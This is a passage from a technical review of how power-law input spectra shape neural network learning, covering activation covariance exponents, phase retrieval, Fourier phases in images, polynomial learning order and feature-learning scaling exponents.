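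Weak directions can still matter when the spectrum is steep. OLMo-2 7B answered 97.0% of a set of four-option science questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy was 96.6% after the ten strongest directions of its features were removed, but it fell to 30.8% when only the fifty strongest were kept and to 15.5% when only the ten strongest were kept.

Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, measured activation covariances in transformers before and after training. The exponent of the eigenvalue decay increased with depth and decreased during training. It was above 1 mainly in deep layers at initialization, and after training it was often below 1. They made these measurements because a theory of linear models relates the best momentum schedule to the inverse of the data's exponent. The schedules that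 worked best correspond to exponents of roughly 1.2 to 1.3, which they describe as consistent with their measurements. Since many trained layers fall below 1, the agreement holds for only some layers.

The exponent may barely change late in training. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) groups the final hidden vectors of a language model by the token that comes next and fits an exponent to the covariance of the group averages. Across six snapshots of the open model OLMoE, taken over 101 billion tokens of late training, the exponent stayed below 1 and varied by less than 0.002. The exponents for the covariances within single groups differed more, and some were above 1.

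These results come from different layers, tokens and fitting methods, so their exponents are not directly comparable. The exponent may also be less useful than a measure of how well the power law fits the spectrum. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) compares the layers of language models and finds that the fit is more informative about a layer's quality. Bumps and plateaus in the spectrum make the fit worse, but they can't be seen from the exponent alone.

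### Finding one direction under power-law inputs

Input anisotropy also affects how quickly a network learns the directions that determine the label. Phase retrieval is a simple test case, in which the label y = (w*·x)² is the squared projection of the input x on an unknown direction w*.

Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, trained a model of the same form, (w·x)², on Gaussian inputs with α > 1 and total variance 1. They assumed unlimited data, so their results concern training time, not sample size. Let s = Σσ_i w_i² and u = Σσ_i w_i w*_i, scaled so that both equal 1 for a perfect fit. Gradient descent with tiny steps then gives

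dw_i/dt = 4σ_i[(1 − 3s)w_i + 2u·w*_i].

If all σ_i are equal, the rates of change of s and u depend only on s and u, so two equations describe the whole process. If the σ_i are unequal, the rate of change of u depends on Σσ_i²w_i w*_i, the rate of change of that sum depends on one with σ_i³, and so on without end. Braun and colleagues handled this by splitting training into phases.

At the start, w is almost unrelated to w* and u is close to zero. With power-law inputs, u reaches a fixed size after a time of order log d, and it grows faster when α is larger. With isotropic inputs of the same total variance, each σ_i is 1/d and u takes a time of order d·log d to reach that size.

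Late in training the advantage reverses. When s and u are close to 1, the equation becomes

dw_i/dt ≈ −8σ_i(w_i − w*_i),

so each weight approaches its target with a time constant of 1/(8σ_i). For α = 2 and d = 1,000, the time constant is 0.2 for the strongest direction and about 206,000 for the weakest. With isotropic inputs it is 125 for every direction. The power-law learner detects the signal much sooner and takes about 1,600 times longer to finish.

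By this approximation, about t^(1/α) directions have been learned at time t. The target weights are random, so the missing directions hold a share t^(-(α−1)/α) of the signal's variance, and the prediction error falls at that rate. Linear regression with a = b = α has the same exponent in training time, so the two problems behave similarly late in training, although the early stage is entirely different. The average error in the weights counts all directions equally, and most of them are weak, so it stays almost flat until u and s have settled.

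### Fourier phases in images

Images raise a similar problem with more structure. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. If the pictures' statistics do not depend on position, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels. The phases carry all higher-order structure, such as edges. A picture built from the amplitudes of a snake photograph and the phases of a bird photograph looks like a noisy photograph of the bird.

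In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a small network to distinguish photographs of cotton from photographs of lace. They tested it on ordinary images and on images whose phases they had swapped between the classes. Early in training it did about equally well on both, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped images than on the ordinary ones, which means it had begun to use the phases.

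They then asked how many samples it takes to learn from phases alone. In their model, one class of N-pixel inputs is Gaussian noise, and the other differs only in the distribution of the phase at a single frequency, so both classes have the same covariance. They train a single neuron, using each sample once. For isotropic inputs, they proved that the neuron learns nothing about the signal with far fewer than N³ samples, and that somewhat more than N³·log²N samples are enough to learn it. For a 32-by-32-pixel patch, N³ is about a billion.

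The number is so large because the signal appears only in fourth-order statistics. The loss depends on the fourth power of the overlap between the neuron's weights and the relevant wave. With random initial weights, the overlap is about 1/√N, so the signal in the loss is only about 1/N².

Unequal amplitudes change this, because the signal is also proportional to σ², where σ is the input eigenvalue at the altered frequency and the average eigenvalue is 1. If σ is about √N, the signal grows to 1/N, and the number of samples needed should be nearly proportional to N. This is a conjecture by Ricci and colleagues, whose calculation replaces the power law with a few large eigenvalues and leaves out one of the terms that describe random fluctuations in training.

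The experiments support the speed-up but not the exact rate. Setting all Fourier amplitudes to one delayed learning considerably. Learning was much faster when both classes had the same natural amplitudes, so that only the phases could distinguish them, than when the amplitudes were flat. The effect appeared in small networks on textures and in a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. In a simulation with N = 300 and six strong frequencies, the neuron first aligned with all six and then dropped the five that were useless for the task.

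The speed-up depends on which eigendirection carries the signal. For α = 1 and N = 1,024, with an average eigenvalue of 1, only the first four eigenvalues exceed √N = 32, and those beyond rank 136 are below 1. A signal at rank 500 is about 13 times weaker than it would be with isotropic inputs. As in phase retrieval, a power law helps a network find strong directions but slows its learning of weak ones.

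### The order in which networks learn polynomials

For a fixed kernel, the eigenvalues set the order of learning. Karkada and colleagues tested whether the same order holds in networks that learn their features. They trained three-layer ReLU networks on fresh samples of Gaussian data or CIFAR-5m images. Each target was a single Hermite polynomial of the principal coordinates, and the Hermite ansatz predicts its eigenvalue λ. They measured the training time (step size times number of steps) until the error fell to 0.1.

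A polynomial's eigenvalue λ predicted well how long a feature-learning network took to learn it, but the time grew as λ^(-1/2), whereas in the lazy regime it would grow as λ^(-1). Both kinds of network learn the polynomials in the same order, but if one polynomial has an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller than another, a lazy network takes 10,000 times longer to learn it, and a feature-learning network takes about 100 times longer.

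The solvable two-layer network may explain the square root. Its exact solution learns direction k at the rate σ_k√(S² + 4g²μ_k)/g², where S = τ_1 + τ_2. With strong feature learning, this is about 2σ_k√μ_k/g. A target with variance 1 that lies entirely on direction k has σ_kμ_k = 1, so √μ_k = 1/√σ_k and the rate is proportional to √σ_k. A weak feature needs a large weight, and a large weight in one layer speeds up learning in the other. The experiments used nonlinear networks, so this explanation is only an analogy.

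### When feature learning improves the exponent

Feature learning can speed up training without improving the time exponent. In the solvable network, it speeds up learning in direction k by a factor of √(1 + 4g²μ_k/S²) over the lazy rate. With Nakamuta and Teramae's settings, this factor is 4.1 at rank 1 and 1.08 at rank 100. The gain shrinks at higher ranks because feature learning in each direction speeds up only that direction, and the time exponent stays at its lazy value, (b−1)/a.

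A network with a single output is different because all directions share the same second layer. The squared weight that the target needs on feature k is v_k²/λ_k ∝ k^(a−b). Its sum over the first J features converges if b > 1 + a. Otherwise it grows as J^(1+a−b), and the squared size of the second layer grows as the square root of that. This size multiplies the learning rate of every direction, so every direction that the network learns speeds up the rest. The network learns direction J when t · J^(-a) · J^((1+a−b)/2) is about 1, which gives

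excess risk ∝ t^(-2(b−1)/(a+b−1)) for b < 1 + a.

When b is close to 1, this exponent is nearly twice the lazy one. The two are equal at b = 1 + a, and feature learning leaves the exponent unchanged for larger b. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) obtained this result from a solvable model in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*. They supported it with experiments in which multilayer networks fit functions on a circle and convolutional networks learned vision tasks.

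All the image-classification targets measured in earlier sections have b < 1 + a, so the theory predicts that feature learning helps on them. For the residual network on CIFAR-5M, with a = 2.0 and b = 1.15, it predicts that the time exponent rises from 0.075 to 0.14. If width still limits the network to about N directions, the compute exponent under the best division of compute rises from 0.05 to 0.07. Halving the error then takes about 15,000 times more compute instead of a million times more.

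With clean labels, the exponent of the learning curve in the number of samples stays at b − 1 (short of saturation) if training changes only the eigenvalues and not the eigenfunctions or their order. In the solvable network, for example, when most of the learning happens in the first layer, a moves from α to its best value, α + β = b, but this improves only the constant in front of the power law.

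Training improves the exponent only if it moves the target to earlier ranks. In Wei and colleagues' kernel measurements, pretraining on ImageNet raised b from 1.07 to 1.18 on CIFAR-10 but left it at 1.20 on Fashion-MNIST. According to the measured learning curves, halving the error on CIFAR-10 takes about 70 times more images with the pretrained network's kernel, compared with 130,000 times more without pretraining.

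The gain from learning features can be largest when the inputs are isotropic. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of squared projections onto 1,000 orthogonal directions in d = 1,000 dimensions. As in the isotropic baseline, a rotation-invariant kernel with 50,000 samples leaves at least about 90% of the target's variance unlearned. A network can search for the directions, but each takes about d numbers to specify, so 50,000 samples can determine at most about 50 of them. Perfectly learning the 50 directions with the largest coefficients leaves 1.1% of the sum of squared coefficients unlearned if the squared coefficients fall as k^(-2), and 31% if they fall as k^(-1.1).

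Defilippis and colleagues (2025) analysed networks of this kind in *Scaling laws and spectra of shallow neural networks in the feature learning regime*. They trained on the full dataset, with isotropic inputs and teacher coefficients that follow a power law. In their theory, the learning-curve exponent depends on the sample size and the strength of weight decay, and the curve plateaus in some settings. Even in this simple case, therefore, feature learning does not give a single improved exponent.
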